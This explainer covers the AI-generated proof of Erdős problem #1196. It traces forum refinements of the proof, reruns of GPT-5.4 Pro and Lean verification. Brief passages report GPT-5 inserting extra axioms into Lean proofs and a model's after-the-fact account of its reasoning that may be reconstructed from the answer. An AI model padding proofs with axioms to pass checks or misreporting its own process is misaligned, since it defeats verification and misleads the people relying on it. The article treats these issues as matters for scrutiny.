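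After the first move, later work could only recover part of the loss. Lichtman's factor of π/4 came from bringing in the second-largest prime factor. In the same forum exchange, he says he had long thought of repeating this step to capture the k largest primes, which might have recovered the full divisibility structure as k grew, but each extra prime added a dimension to an optimization problem involving integrals. His 2023 paper solves the trivial case k = 1, but the general problem seemed quite complicated. He had occasionally asked Noam Brown at OpenAI about it, and more recently Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, with mixed results for small k. The von Mangoldt chain accounts for all the prime factors at once, and the only integrals in the proof have a single variable.

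## What did the forum discussion add?

After the proof settled problem #1196, the discussion on Bloom's website continued for weeks, mostly about the method. Tao had given a reason for this in an early comment, which heise online's *Creative solution* also reports. He wrote that the AI-generated paper had "inadvertently highlighted a tighter connection" between the anatomy of integers and the theory of Markov processes than anyone had made explicit before. In hindsight, he could see hints of this connection in older papers. If he was right, the von Mangoldt chain should help prove more than one theorem.

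### A weight that the chain preserves exactly

The cleaned-up proof is clumsy in one place because its weight, 1/(n log n), is only sub-invariant. In each step, a number n receives slightly less than this weight from its multiples, so the starting mass b(n) has to supply the difference at every n in the range.

Tao suspected that a small correction to the weight would eliminate the shortfall. He proposed starting with 1/(n log n), running the chain for k steps, and examining the weight at each number as k grows. No step increases the weight at any number, so the weights converge, but there is a risk that the limit is zero everywhere.

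It isn't. Alexeev and colleagues record in a footnote that Tao conjectured the existence of an exactly invariant weight and that George Lowther, another contributor to the thread, proved it. The number theorist Will Sawin and Barreto independently found a formula:

ν(n) = ∫ log n / (ζ(s) n^s) ds for n > 1, and ν(1) = 1,

where s runs from 1 to infinity and ζ is the Riemann zeta function.

To check the formula, let the chain take one step. The amount that arrives at n is

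Σ ν(nq) · Λ(q)/log(nq) = ∫ n^(−s) · [Σ Λ(q)/q^s] / ζ(s) ds,

because the log(nq) inside ν(nq) cancels the one in the transition probability. The sum in brackets equals −ζ′(s)/ζ(s), so the integrand is n^(−s) times the derivative of 1/ζ(s). Integrating by parts moves the derivative over to n^(−s), which produces a factor log n and gives back ν(n).

With such a weight, the chain can also run upwards. Start at 1, and move from n to nq with probability

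[ν(nq)/ν(n)] · Λ(q)/log(nq).

These probabilities add up to 1, which is equivalent to the invariance of ν. The upward chain passes through each n with probability ν(n). If this holds for the smaller divisors of n, then the chain arrives at n from n/q with probability ν(n/q) · [ν(n)/ν(n/q)] · Λ(q)/log n = ν(n) · Λ(q)/log n. Adding over all q that divide n gives ν(n), since the values of Λ(q) add up to log n.

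A primitive set meets the chain at most once, so Σ ν(a) ≤ 1 for every primitive set A, with no error term and no condition on the size of its members. Problem #1196 then follows from comparing ν(n) with 1/(n log n). For large n, the ratio of ν(n) to 1/(n log n) is 1 − 2γ/log n, up to an error of order 1/log² n, where γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.5772…. This second proof needs neither the cutoff X nor the inequality that keeps b(n) nonnegative.

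### Smaller error terms

The model's output left the constant in front of 1/log x unspecified. The invariant weight supplies one:

f(A) ≤ 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

Nat Sothanaphan, working with GPT, analysed a variant of the first proof and halved it:

f(A) ≤ 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

Ignoring terms of order 1/log² x, the two bounds are about 1.084 and 1.042 at x = 1,000,000, where 1/log² x is about 0.005. The bound with 2γ doesn't fall to 1.042 until x reaches a trillion.

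The constant γ is implicit in the last line of the first proof. The sum of 1/n over the numbers below x is log x + γ, plus an error that vanishes as x grows, and dividing by log x gives 1 + γ/log x. A sharper estimate than Mertens's for the sum of Λ(q)/q reduces the other errors in that line to order 1/log² x.

The inequality Σ ν(a) ≤ 1 also gives an explicit numerical bound, which the O-notation does not. At n = 1,000,000, ν(n) is about 92.4 percent of 1/(n log n), and the percentage rises with n. So the Erdős sum of any primitive set of numbers from a million upwards is at most 1/0.924, or about 1.08.

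Even that error term is probably much larger than it needs to be. The numbers with exactly 20 prime factors are all above a million, and their Erdős sum is 0.99999. Alexeev and colleagues think it natural to conjecture a much smaller error term, though proving one might require the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when they wrote. They also doubt that the von Mangoldt chain is the best tool for this, because it can jump over primitive sets, as when it moves directly from 12 to 3.

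### Dividing by one prime at a time

On the forum, Tao tried to get rid of the jumps by proposing a chain that removes one prime factor in each step. It moves from n to n/p with probability a log p/log n, where p^a is the highest power of p that divides n. From 12, this chain goes to 6 with probability 0.558 and to 4 with probability 0.442, but never to 3.

Such a chain, if it starts at a number with more than k prime factors, passes through exactly one number with k prime factors. Tao therefore expected its invariant weight to sum to exactly 1 over the numbers with k prime factors, for each k, and he hoped for a better error term.

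Barreto replied with a formula. Write P(s) for the sum of 1/p^s over all primes. His weight is

a(n) · log n · ∫ n^(−s) e^(−P(s)) ds,

where s again runs from 1 to infinity and a(n) is 1 divided by the factorials of all the exponents in the factorization of n. For n = 72 = 2³ · 3², for example, a(n) is 1/(3! · 2!), or 1/12. Barreto showed that the chain preserves this weight and that its total over the numbers with exactly k prime factors is 1, as Tao had predicted. The calculation ends with the integral of y^k e^(−y) divided by k!, the same one that explains why the Erdős sums of these layers tend to 1.

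For some n, the factorials make the weight too small to prove #1196. If n is large and has no repeated prime factor, the weight is about 1.37 times 1/(n log n), which is more than the proof requires. If n is divisible by 8 but not by 16, and has no other repeated prime factor, the factor 1/3! reduces the 1.37 to about 0.23. With ten factors of 2, the divisor is 10!, about 3.6 million. Multiplying the weight by a constant, as the argument for the Mertens chain does with e^γ, can't fix this, because no constant is large enough for every n.

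This made the original chain look exceptional. Tao called it a "minor miracle" that the chain's invariant weight does not depend on how n factors. By contrast, his own paper on the Collatz problem, which concerns the rule that halves an even number and replaces an odd number n by 3n + 1, used a nearly invariant weight that depended in a messy way on powers of 3. He named this dependence as the main reason the paper was so complicated.

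Sawin then pointed out that each of these chains has many invariant weights. One can put almost any weight on very large numbers and let the chain run for a long time, and some features of the starting weight will survive. For example, every divisor of a squarefree number (one with no repeated prime factor) is also squarefree, so a weight that starts on squarefree numbers stays on them. The von Mangoldt chain therefore has a second invariant weight, for which Barreto had written down a formula in the same post. This weight is useless for #1196 because it is zero at every number that isn't squarefree, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12.

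Sawin thought the factorials came from how Barreto had obtained an explicit formula, not from the single-prime chain itself. He suspected that the chain also has an invariant weight close to 1/(n log n), though perhaps one with no elegant formula. Tao agreed, and said this explained a paradox he had sensed but had not been able to identify. The two chains behave almost identically because a typical large number has few repeated primes, which are small, and both chains mostly remove large primes.

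Sawin was less hopeful about a better error term. The bound depends on the n at which the weight is smallest relative to 1/(n log n), so a weight that varies with the small prime factors of n is at a disadvantage, regardless of its average size.

Alexeev and colleagues eventually proved a theorem using the single-prime idea. They changed the probabilities, restricted the chain to odd numbers, and showed that 1/(n log n) is sub-invariant for the resulting chain. The theorem implies the 1966 conjecture in its original form, but doesn't give the 1/log x rate.

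### A proof by balancing flows

Another version of the argument does without an invariant weight. It treats the whole numbers as junctions in a network of pipes, with a fixed flow from nq to n of

Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

This is the amount that flows from nq to n in the first proof when every number carries its target weight. The flow out of n is exactly 1/(n log n), again because the values of Λ over the divisors of n add up to log n. The flow into n is 1/(n log n) + O(1/(n log² n)) by Mertens's estimate, so the two flows are nearly equal when n is large.

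Let A be a finite primitive set whose members are all at least x, and let the region be every divisor of a member of A that is at least x. For A = {12, 18} and x = 4, the region is {4, 6, 9, 12, 18}. A flow between two numbers in the region, such as the one from 12 to 6, leaves one and enters the other, so it cancels out of the total. The flow into the region must therefore nearly equal the flow out, since the small imbalances at all the numbers from x upwards add up to only O(1/log x).

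Each member of A receives all its inflow from outside the region. If 12 is in A, for example, its inflow comes from 24, 36, 48 and other multiples of 12. None of these can be in the region, because then 12 would divide another member of A. So the total flow into the region is at least f(A), minus an error of order 1/log x.

A number in the region sends flow only to its own divisors, and any divisor that is at least x is also in the region. Flow can therefore leave the region only by dropping below x, as it does from 12 to 3. The first proof already contains an estimate of 1 + O(1/log x) for all the flow that drops below x. Since the flow into the region nearly equals the flow out, f(A) is at most 1 + O(1/log x).

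This version improves on the first proof by allowing the balance at a number to be off in either direction. It has no starting mass that could turn negative, so it doesn't need the inequality for the zeta function and its alternating series. One contributor to the thread liked this version because it shows the two roles of Λ. Summing Λ over the divisors of n makes the outflow exact, and summing it over the multiples makes the total crossing come to 1 instead of something larger such as e^γ.

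### Clocks attached to the primes

The most surprising addition came from further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the same problem, which the consultancy Arb Research shared with Tao. In two of these runs, the model built a divisibility chain from random clocks. A long forum post then developed this construction into what Alexeev and colleagues call the *zeta process*.

Each prime p gets an endless row of clocks. All the clocks are independent, and each rings once, at a random time. The probability that a clock for p has not rung by time s is 1/p^s. At time 3, for example, this probability is 1/8 for p = 2 and 1/125 for p = 5.

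At any time s greater than 1, the clocks determine a whole number. The exponent of each prime is the number of silent clocks in its row before the first one that has rung. If the row for 2 begins with two silent clocks, the row for 3 begins with one, and the first clock in every other row has rung, the number is 2² · 3 = 12. Only finitely many primes have a positive exponent, because the sum of 1/p^s over the primes is finite when s is above 1.

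As time passes, more clocks ring and the exponents can only fall, so each number that appears divides all the earlier ones. The numbers are very large close to time 1 and eventually reach 1.

Suppose the number is 12. Three clocks can change it:

- If the second clock for 2 rings next, the exponent of 2 falls to 1 and the number becomes 6.
- If the first clock for 2 rings next, the exponent of 2 falls to 0, even though the second clock is still silent, and the number becomes 3.
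- If the first clock for 3 rings next, the number becomes 4.

A clock for p that has not yet rung rings at rate log p, however long it has been running. The three moves from 12 therefore have probabilities log 2/log 12, log 2/log 12 and log 3/log 12, the same as in the von Mangoldt chain. The chain can jump from 12 directly to 3 because the clocks in a row can ring out of order.

The formula for ν(n) now has a meaning too, as the probability that n > 1 ever appears in the chain. For the prime p to have exponent a at time s, the first a clocks in its row must not have rung and the next must have, which has probability p^(−as)(1 − p^(−s)). Multiplying over all primes gives 1/(ζ(s) n^s) as the probability that the number at time s is n. While it is n, it changes at the rate log n. Any number greater than 1 that appears disappears exactly once, so the probability that n ever appears is the integral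 of log n/(ζ(s) n^s) over s from 1 to infinity, which is ν(n). A primitive set meets the chain at most once, so Σ ν(a) ≤ 1 follows again.

The forum post and its follow-ups also used the clocks for different questions. When a large number n drops to n/q, the ratio log q/log n is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so each drop works like breaking a stick at a random point and keeping one piece. Getting from n down to small numbers takes about log log n drops on average. This fits Hardy and Ramanujan's classical theorem that a typical number n has about log log n different prime factors, or five to six for a number with a hundred digits. The post sketches proofs of this theorem and two other known ones about prime factors, mostly in a weaker form that uses a less demanding notion of "typical" than usual. One follow-up adapts the process to problem #1217, a question about divisibility chains.

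In his blog post, Tao suggests that the zeta process could lead to a "developmental anatomy of integers", which would study how a large number gains or loses prime factors over time. In this picture, entering a given primitive set is an event that can happen at most once as a number develops. Sawin found an analogue of the method for polynomials over finite fields, and Ofir Gorodetsky, who co-wrote *On Erdős sums of almost primes*, found one for permutations, in which deleting cycles replaces dividing by primes.

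### The thread as a test of the proof

Before the forum discussion, the case for the proof rested largely on a few experts who had read it and found it convincing. Rederiving a theorem is a harder test than reading its proof, because a reader can accept a false step, while someone who tries to derive a false theorem by a different method will usually get stuck or reach a different answer.

The routes are not fully independent, because they all rely on two facts. A primitive set meets a divisibility chain at most once, and the values of Λ over the divisors of n add up to log n. The flow version also takes its estimate of what crosses x from the first proof. The argument with the invariant weight uses neither that estimate nor the inequality for the starting mass, so a mistake in either would not have affected it. The two shared facts are simple enough for a reader to check by hand for n =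 12.

The discussion was also good evidence that people understood the method and had not merely accepted the model's output as correct. Tao predicted that an exactly invariant weight exists and that the weight for the single-prime chain adds up to 1 over each layer. Others later confirmed both predictions. When Tao read too much into Barreto's factorials, Sawin saw why, and Tao publicly changed his mind.

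Some posts in the thread did not get this kind of attention. Bloom's website has a warning that nobody checks that comments are correct, and several posts are mostly text from language models. One participant had ChatGPT draw a poster of the result, and another, with help from GPT-5.5 Thinking, found four major errors in it, including a downward chain that did not go where it should. A long post with proposed exact constants for some restricted families of numbers ended with a question about a doubtful step and had no reply by 1 June.

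## Could the model find the proof again, and do we know how it found it?

Anyone can check the proof of #1196 without knowing anything about GPT-5.4 Pro, and it would be just as correct if the model had found it by chance. But how the model found it matters for judging what the model can do, because a single correct proof could come from a model that regularly solves such problems or from one that fails a thousand times for every success.

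### The published summary

Tao wanted to see the record of the model's reasoning to find out whether it had tried many nearby approaches by brute force. Another contributor posted a link to Price's chat, which includes a summary of the 80 minutes of reasoning.

One reader described the summary in the thread on Bloom's website. Early on, the model has the idea of controlling a primitive set with a random chain that passes through each number often enough, which is essentially the final proof. About halfway through, it drops this idea and tries different directions, at one point searching for counterexamples. (Price's prompt had asked for a proof or a disproof.) It then returns to the random chain with weights closer to those of the Mertens chain, but the von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary.

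The Mertens chain can only prove a bound of 1.781, and the summary doesn't explain the most important step, which is how the model got from there to a chain that proves a bound of 1. The reader called the process chaotic and full of dead ends, but added that the early thinking of many human mathematicians would probably look much the same.

The von Mangoldt function may still have appeared in the full reasoning, because ChatGPT shows only a digest. In the Hacker News discussion that pr337h4m started, one commenter enjoyed the "rare feeling of watching the search itself", but the digest doesn't show the decisive step. A contributor to Bloom's forum suggested that OpenAI may withhold the full reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models.

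Tao (2026) treats this as a general problem in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Human authors can help others absorb a proof by describing their insights and false starts, but he writes that current AI tools, especially proprietary models, are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process".

### Asking the model afterwards

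A computer scientist on the forum tried to recover the missing step by continuing Price's chat. On 17 April, they asked GPT-5.4 Pro for a "provenance audit" of its solution, an account of where its ideas had come from. They had a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, write the questions.

Tao found the result somewhat helpful but "still inconclusive at the most critical components". He wanted to know where the idea of the von Mangoldt process first appeared, and why the model kept it when it had abandoned so many others. Solving a problem requires picking the one workable idea out of many bad ones, and he could see little of that filtering in the published reasoning. He tentatively suggested that these models are still weak at developing strategy.

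The computer scientist then used Tao's post to extend the audit. According to a summary by GPT-5.4 Thinking, the audit still didn't find where the von Mangoldt idea first appeared, but it suggested that the idea survived because its defects were "more repairable" than those of its rivals. For example, an approach based on the smallest prime factor kept running into the same obstacle after several attempted repairs. With the von Mangoldt process, each doubt led to a small check, which the argument passed.

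This may be what happened, but almost any successful search fits the description. Once a proof exists, it is easy to say that the idea that worked had repairable defects and the abandoned ones did not. The finished proof was also in the conversation when the model answered, so the model could have produced a plausible account of the search from the proof alone.

According to GPT-5.4 Thinking, quoted in another post, OpenAI research found that follow-up questions can bring out a model's unstated reasoning, especially when the model still has access to its earlier hidden thoughts. Nobody in the thread established that GPT-5.4 Pro had this access. Without the full record of its reasoning, nobody can check its answers to such questions either.

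### The missing failures

In his reply to the first audit, Tao raised the further possibility that the summary showed no coherent strategy because there was none. He pointed out that people run thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems, and that forum readers hear almost exclusively about those that succeed or partly succeed. The proof could be the product of "throwing things repeatedly at the wall and seeing what sticks".

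Survivorship bias can make a weak method look strong. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem and a thousand people try, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them gets a proof. Whoever succeeds posts it, and the others have little reason to mention their failures.

Tao had made a similar complaint in an earlier social media post, adding that negative results are also less likely to go viral. In early 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that only about one or two percent of the attempts in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems had succeeded. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes announced AI solutions in general as "a numerator without a denominator".

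We can't calculate a success rate for #1196 because we don't know how many attempts were made. Price got the proof with one prompt, but he had been giving Erdős problems to the AI from time to time, and there is no published count of the ones it failed to solve. We also don't know how many other people had tried #1196. One Hacker News commenter said that people had already run all the Erdős problems through language models, and took the new proof as a sign that the models were getting stronger. Others replied that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an earlier failure might have been bad luck.

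Tao proposed running more instances of the models on #1196 with internet access turned off, to see how they perform and whether their reasoning looks different. He asked anyone who tried this to announce it in advance and commit to reporting the results, positive or negative.

### Ten more runs

Tao later reported that Arb Research had shared ten separate runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on #1196 with him. The prompts asked the model not to search the internet. Another contributor got the run times from Gavin Leech of Arb Research and posted them with the length of each output:

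| Run | Time | Output (bytes) | Claimed a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | No |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | Yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | Yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | Yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | Yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | No |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | Yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | Yes |

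The eight runs that ended with a claimed proof took 55 minutes on average, and all of them were faster than Price's.

Tao wrote that the other runs rated the claim as plausible, while the contributor who posted the times wrote that they found no proof. Both could be true, since a model can judge a conjecture plausible without proving it. Run 8 lasted only two minutes but produced the longest output, and Leech thought it might have "bugged out". If so, the fair count is eight out of nine.

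GPT-5.4 Pro could apparently find *a* proof again, and usually did, but it took different routes. In almost all the runs it used a random chain, and in many it called this the "Lubell method", after Lubell's 1966 argument. In several runs it reached the sharper inequality Σ ν(a) ≤ 1, which contributors had also derived on the forum. But according to Tao, it didn't highlight the von Mangoldt process in any run. In runs 4 and 7 it instead built its chains from the random clocks that later became the zeta process. Those clocks produce the von Mangoldt chain, but the model didn't name it.

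It is less clear how many of the eight proofs are correct. Tao relied on "a quick reading", and nobody in the thread reported checking them all line by line. The runs with the clocks have the best evidence, because a long forum post worked out that construction in detail. Alexeev and colleagues write in a footnote that the zeta process was implicit in several of Arb's proofs. The runs that reached the sharper inequality ended with a true statement, but a flawed argument can also reach a true conclusion.

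The runs also fell short of the experiment Tao had asked for. Nothing in the thread suggests that anyone announced them beforehand, and asking a model not to search is a weaker safeguard than turning off its internet access. Price's proof was public by the time Tao wrote about the runs, but if the model had copied it, one would expect above all to find the von Mangoldt process in its output.

Even without an announcement, selective reporting can't plausibly explain Arb's eight reported successes in ten runs, unless most of the claimed proofs are wrong. If GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof in only one run out of ten on average, the chance of at least eight successes in a batch of ten would be less than one in two million, so Arb would have had to discard an enormous number of bad batches to get this one. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate, and eight successes are compatible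 with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

The reruns on Hacker News add little evidence, because the solution was already public and none of the commenters said an expert had checked their result. One reported that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Pro, took 17 minutes to produce a proof of the same bound, 1 + O(1/log x). Another got an answer in 20 minutes but couldn't tell whether it was right, and a third, on the free plan, didn't get close to a proof.

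### Luck, algebra or an easier problem

After seeing that Barreto's weight for the single-prime chain could not prove #1196, Tao at first wrote that the AI had been "lucky" to find the one approach that worked. Sawin replied that the success of the von Mangoldt chain was "not exactly luck", because the formula for the mass arriving at n does not depend on how n factors. He still suspected some luck, because AI's record on similar problems was not good enough for him to expect it always to find such things. He and Tao then agreed that the single-prime chain probably has a usable weight too, which weakened the case for luck because the model's approach was probably not the only one that works.

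Another contributor suggested that the algebra could have led the model to the von Mangoldt function. Suppose a chain moves from n to n/q with probability w(q)/C(n), where w is still to be chosen and C(n) is the sum of w(q) over all divisors q of n. For the proof to work, no number m may receive more than its own weight, 1/(m log m), in one step. This means that

log m · Σ w(q)/(q · log(mq) · C(mq)) ≤ 1

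for every m. The awkward part is C(mq), which depends on all the divisors of mq. When the contributor tried to reverse-engineer the proof with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model kept steering towards C(mq) = log(mq), because otherwise the sum "has no reason to simplify".

That choice determines w completely, because its values over the divisors of n must add up to log n. Taking n = 1 gives w(1) = 0, and n = 2 gives w(2) = log 2. Then n = 4 gives w(4) = log 4 − log 2 = log 2, and n = 6 gives w(6) = log 6 − log 2 − log 3 = 0. Continuing in this way produces the von Mangoldt function.

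So a single guess, made to simplify a sum, is enough to find the chain, without any insight about prime powers. But the contributor was working backwards from a known answer, with a different model, and admitted that the reasons were "rather ad hoc". The calculation shows one way GPT-5.4 Pro could have found the chain, though it may have found it another way.

The third interpretation is that the problem was easier than experts had thought. Tao told Scientific American that this was beginning to emerge, and that there had been "some kind of mental block". After reading the Arb runs, he wrote in a comment, which heise online also quotes, that several natural approaches make the problem quite tractable. Someone else in the thread took the many workable variations as a sign that the method was robust. They doubted that a model could stumble on a completely new approach without any motivation,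 because there are too many possibilities to search blindly.

The Arb runs fit this reading best. Nearly every run settled on a random chain, whereas a blind search should have tried many different approaches. A random chain is a natural place to start for anyone who sees a primitive set as an *antichain*, the combinatorial term for a collection in which no member lies below another, because Lubell's method is a standard tool for antichains. People who came to the problem through Erdős's 1935 paper started somewhere else. The proof was "easier" only in a relative sense, since Lichtman had tried to prove the conjecture and got stuck, and the ease became apparent only after an attempt had started from the right place.

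Price's run may still have found the von Mangoldt process by luck. That process is prominent in only one of the eleven runs that the thread describes.

### One problem out of many

Arb's runs give a success rate only for #1196, which had attracted attention because GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved it, so they don't show how often the model solves open problems in general. Alexeev and colleagues report that a similar run also proved #1217, the question about divisibility chains, but they don't say how many runs failed on other problems.

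To get a general success rate, researchers have to choose the problems before they know the results. Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom did this with 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom selected them for their interest and difficulty. Each of five AI systems got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and only proofs that passed a computer check were accepted. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems and the other four systems solved none. Epoch AI (2026) has since published transcripts of some successful attempts, including the models' reasoning and the code they ran, the kind of record Tao wanted for #1196.

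Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave newer GPT models up to three attempts at each. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, 82 of them on the first attempt. No experts checked the answers, and some counterexamples only exploited careless wording, for example by using the trivial group, which whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude. The rate of roughly 60 percent is higher than the 3 percent on Bloom's problems partly because the checking was looser and partly because Bloom had picked some of the hardest he could find.

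## What did the Lean check establish?

By 29 April 2026, about two weeks after Price's run, heise online had reported that a proof of #1196 passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The check is very strong evidence that the conjecture is true. It is weaker evidence that the text GPT-5.4 Pro wrote is correct, because the argument first had to be translated into Lean, and the translation can differ from the original.

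### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step is checked, down to the axioms and the rules of logic. An ordinary published proof skips many steps that its readers can fill in, but a Lean proof can't skip any. It can, however, use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, a shared library.

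In Lean, a theorem works like a function. The theorem "if n > 1, then log n is not 0" takes a proof that n > 1 and returns a proof that log n is not 0. A long proof is one large expression built from such functions, and Lean checks it by confirming that every function receives the kind of input it requires.

For example, the proof of #1196 uses the fact that the probabilities Λ(q)/log n add up to 1. On paper, this takes one line, because the values of Λ(q) add up to log n, and log n divided by log n is 1. In Lean, the rule that a/a = 1 requires a proof that a is not 0. The code therefore doesn't compile without a proof that log n is not 0, which requires n > 1.

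A small program called the kernel does the checking. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Lean's reliability does not depend on the much larger programs that help people write proofs, because they only produce the expression and pass it to the kernel. The same is true of an AI system that writes the code, because the kernel will reject its wrong attempts, however many it makes.

A reader can rely on a Lean theorem without reading its proof, but still has to trust or check the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the wording of the theorem.

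The axioms are the easiest to check, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard ones. A gap in the proof, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry", appears in the list as an extra axiom. The list is worth checking when an AI has written the code. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025), one Lean user recalled a podcast that mentioned GPT-5's propensity to insert axioms. Comparator, a tool for Lean, automatically checks a proof against a separately written statement and a list of permitted axioms.

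The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that the kernel wrongly accepted. An unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, let the disproof pass there too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving a bug report. The kernel that accepted the proof of #1196 in April did not have this fix.

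That is only a remote worry for #1196. The false proof worked by sending a specially built definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the error. A proof about sums and divisors doesn't need such a definition, and experts had also accepted the argument on paper. Anyone who still has doubts can use more checkers than existed in April. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. One of the four has a computer-checked proof of consistency.

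### The formalization by Gauss

The Californian start-up Math, Inc. makes Gauss, an AI system that translates written mathematics into Lean. Lichtman had helped present the company's earlier work. According to Nature, Barreto used the company's software to formalize #1196 automatically. Nature calls this a rare case, because people can still express only a limited range of mathematics in Lean. The Decoder's early report described the formal check as under way, so Gauss finished within about two weeks of Price's run.

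The code is in a public repository, math-inc/Erdos1196. Alexeev and colleagues cite it as *Primitive Sets Above x in Lean* and identify the exact version, which runs on a preliminary release of Lean 4.30. They don't quote the theorem as it appears in the code, list its axioms or give its length. How much anyone shortened the code afterwards and how much people guided Gauss are also unconfirmed.

An earlier project gives some idea of the human role. In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that Gauss had formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given size, in about 25,000 lines of Lean. People wrote the detailed plan that Gauss followed and added intermediate steps when it got stuck. They also checked the most important Lean statements by hand, because Gauss sometimes got a statement wrong.

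By March 2026, Gauss needed less help. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that for a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". Math, Inc. (2026) also had Gauss tidy up its sphere-packing code, which shrank from 500,000 lines at its peak to about 200,000. Since #1196 came a month later and has a much shorter proof, Nature's description of the process as automatic is plausible.

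The proof was also unusually well suited to Lean because its mathematics is elementary. A short proof that relies on deep theorems can take far more work to formalize. Epoch AI cites an 18-page AI proof about another Erdős problem, on distances between points, that took 1.2 million lines to formalize, mainly because one deep result it uses was not yet in Lean.

AI systems have since produced much larger Lean proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales puts at 13 million lines. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described mathematicians racing to verify an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

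### Which proof did Lean check?

Alexeev and colleagues write that Gauss formalized "a version of our proof", while Nature describes the same work as a formalization of ChatGPT's solution. Both can be right, since the proof by Alexeev and colleagues grew out of the model's. The check began within days of the run, when the model's own write-up was available, and ended before the eight-author paper came out in May, but these dates don't settle which version Gauss started from. It may have been the raw output, the shorter version by Lichtman and Tao, or something in between.

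Even if Gauss started from the raw output, the check would not certify that text. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain why by distinguishing two tasks. In the first, an AI receives a written proof and a theorem already stated in Lean, and succeeds if it produces any code for that theorem that Lean accepts. In the second, it must translate the written proof faithfully, step by step. Lean can confirm success only at the first task, because an AI that runs into a mistake in the written proof may replace the faulty step with one that works.

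Suppose the raw output had given a bad argument for the bound Σ Λ(q)/q^(1+u) ≤ 1/u. Gauss could have found a different argument, since the bound is true, and Lean would have accepted the code without revealing the mistake. There is no sign that this happened with #1196, but because it could have, the evidence for the model's own reasoning has to come from the experts who read it. In another case, Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof.

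### Matching the Lean statement to the conjecture

The kernel confirms that a proof proves the statement in the code. Whether that statement is the one people care about is a separate question, and the answer is sometimes no. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't even state the main theorem of the paper. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

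The post also shows how small a mistake can be. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for n ≥ 3. A careless Lean version leaves out the requirement that the numbers be positive. That version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and a = b = c = 0 is a solution.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of problems stated in Lean, includes a version of #1196. It is unconfirmed whether Gauss proved this exact wording, but any correct version needs much the same parts. In simplified Lean, the conjecture looks like this:

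```
∃ o : ℕ → ℝ, (o tends to 0 at infinity) ∧
  ∀ x > 0, ∀ A ⊆ {n : ℕ | n ≥ x},
    Primitive A → ∑' a ∈ A, 1 / (a * log a) < 1 + o x
```

| Part of the Lean statement | Part of the conjecture |
|---|---|
| ∃ o, with o tending to 0 | There is an error term o(1) |
| ∀ x > 0 | For every starting point x |
| ∀ A ⊆ {n : ℕ \| n ≥ x} | For every set of whole numbers that are at least x |
| Primitive A | No member divides another |
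| ∑' a ∈ A, 1/(a * log a) | The Erdős sum f(A) |
| < 1 + o x | The sum is below 1 + o(1) |

The order of the first two lines matters. The error term comes before x and A, so the same one has to work for every set. If A came first, each set could have its own error term, and the statement would be trivial. A given set lies above only finitely many values of x, so its error term could be as large as needed at those values and 0 everywhere else.

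The symbol ℕ, for the natural numbers, matters just as much. If A could contain any real number, then every nonzero number would divide every other. For example, 2 would divide 3, because 3 is 2 times 1.5. The definition in *Formal Conjectures* ignores pairs that divide each other, so it would count every set of positive real numbers as primitive. The statement would then be false, because A could contain a million numbers close to x.

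Two of Lean's conventions could also cause trouble. The first is that dividing by 0 gives 0. This affects only the number 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the set {1} gets an Erdős sum of 0, which causes no problem.

The other is that the symbol ∑' gives 0 for an infinite sum that diverges. A primitive set with an infinite Erdős sum would therefore pass the test in the last line, even though it would refute the conjecture. The statement itself rules out such a set. Every finite subset of a primitive set is also primitive, so the statement applies to it and keeps its sum below 1 + o(x). Since the terms are positive and all the finite sums stay below one bound, the whole sum is finite and within that bound too.

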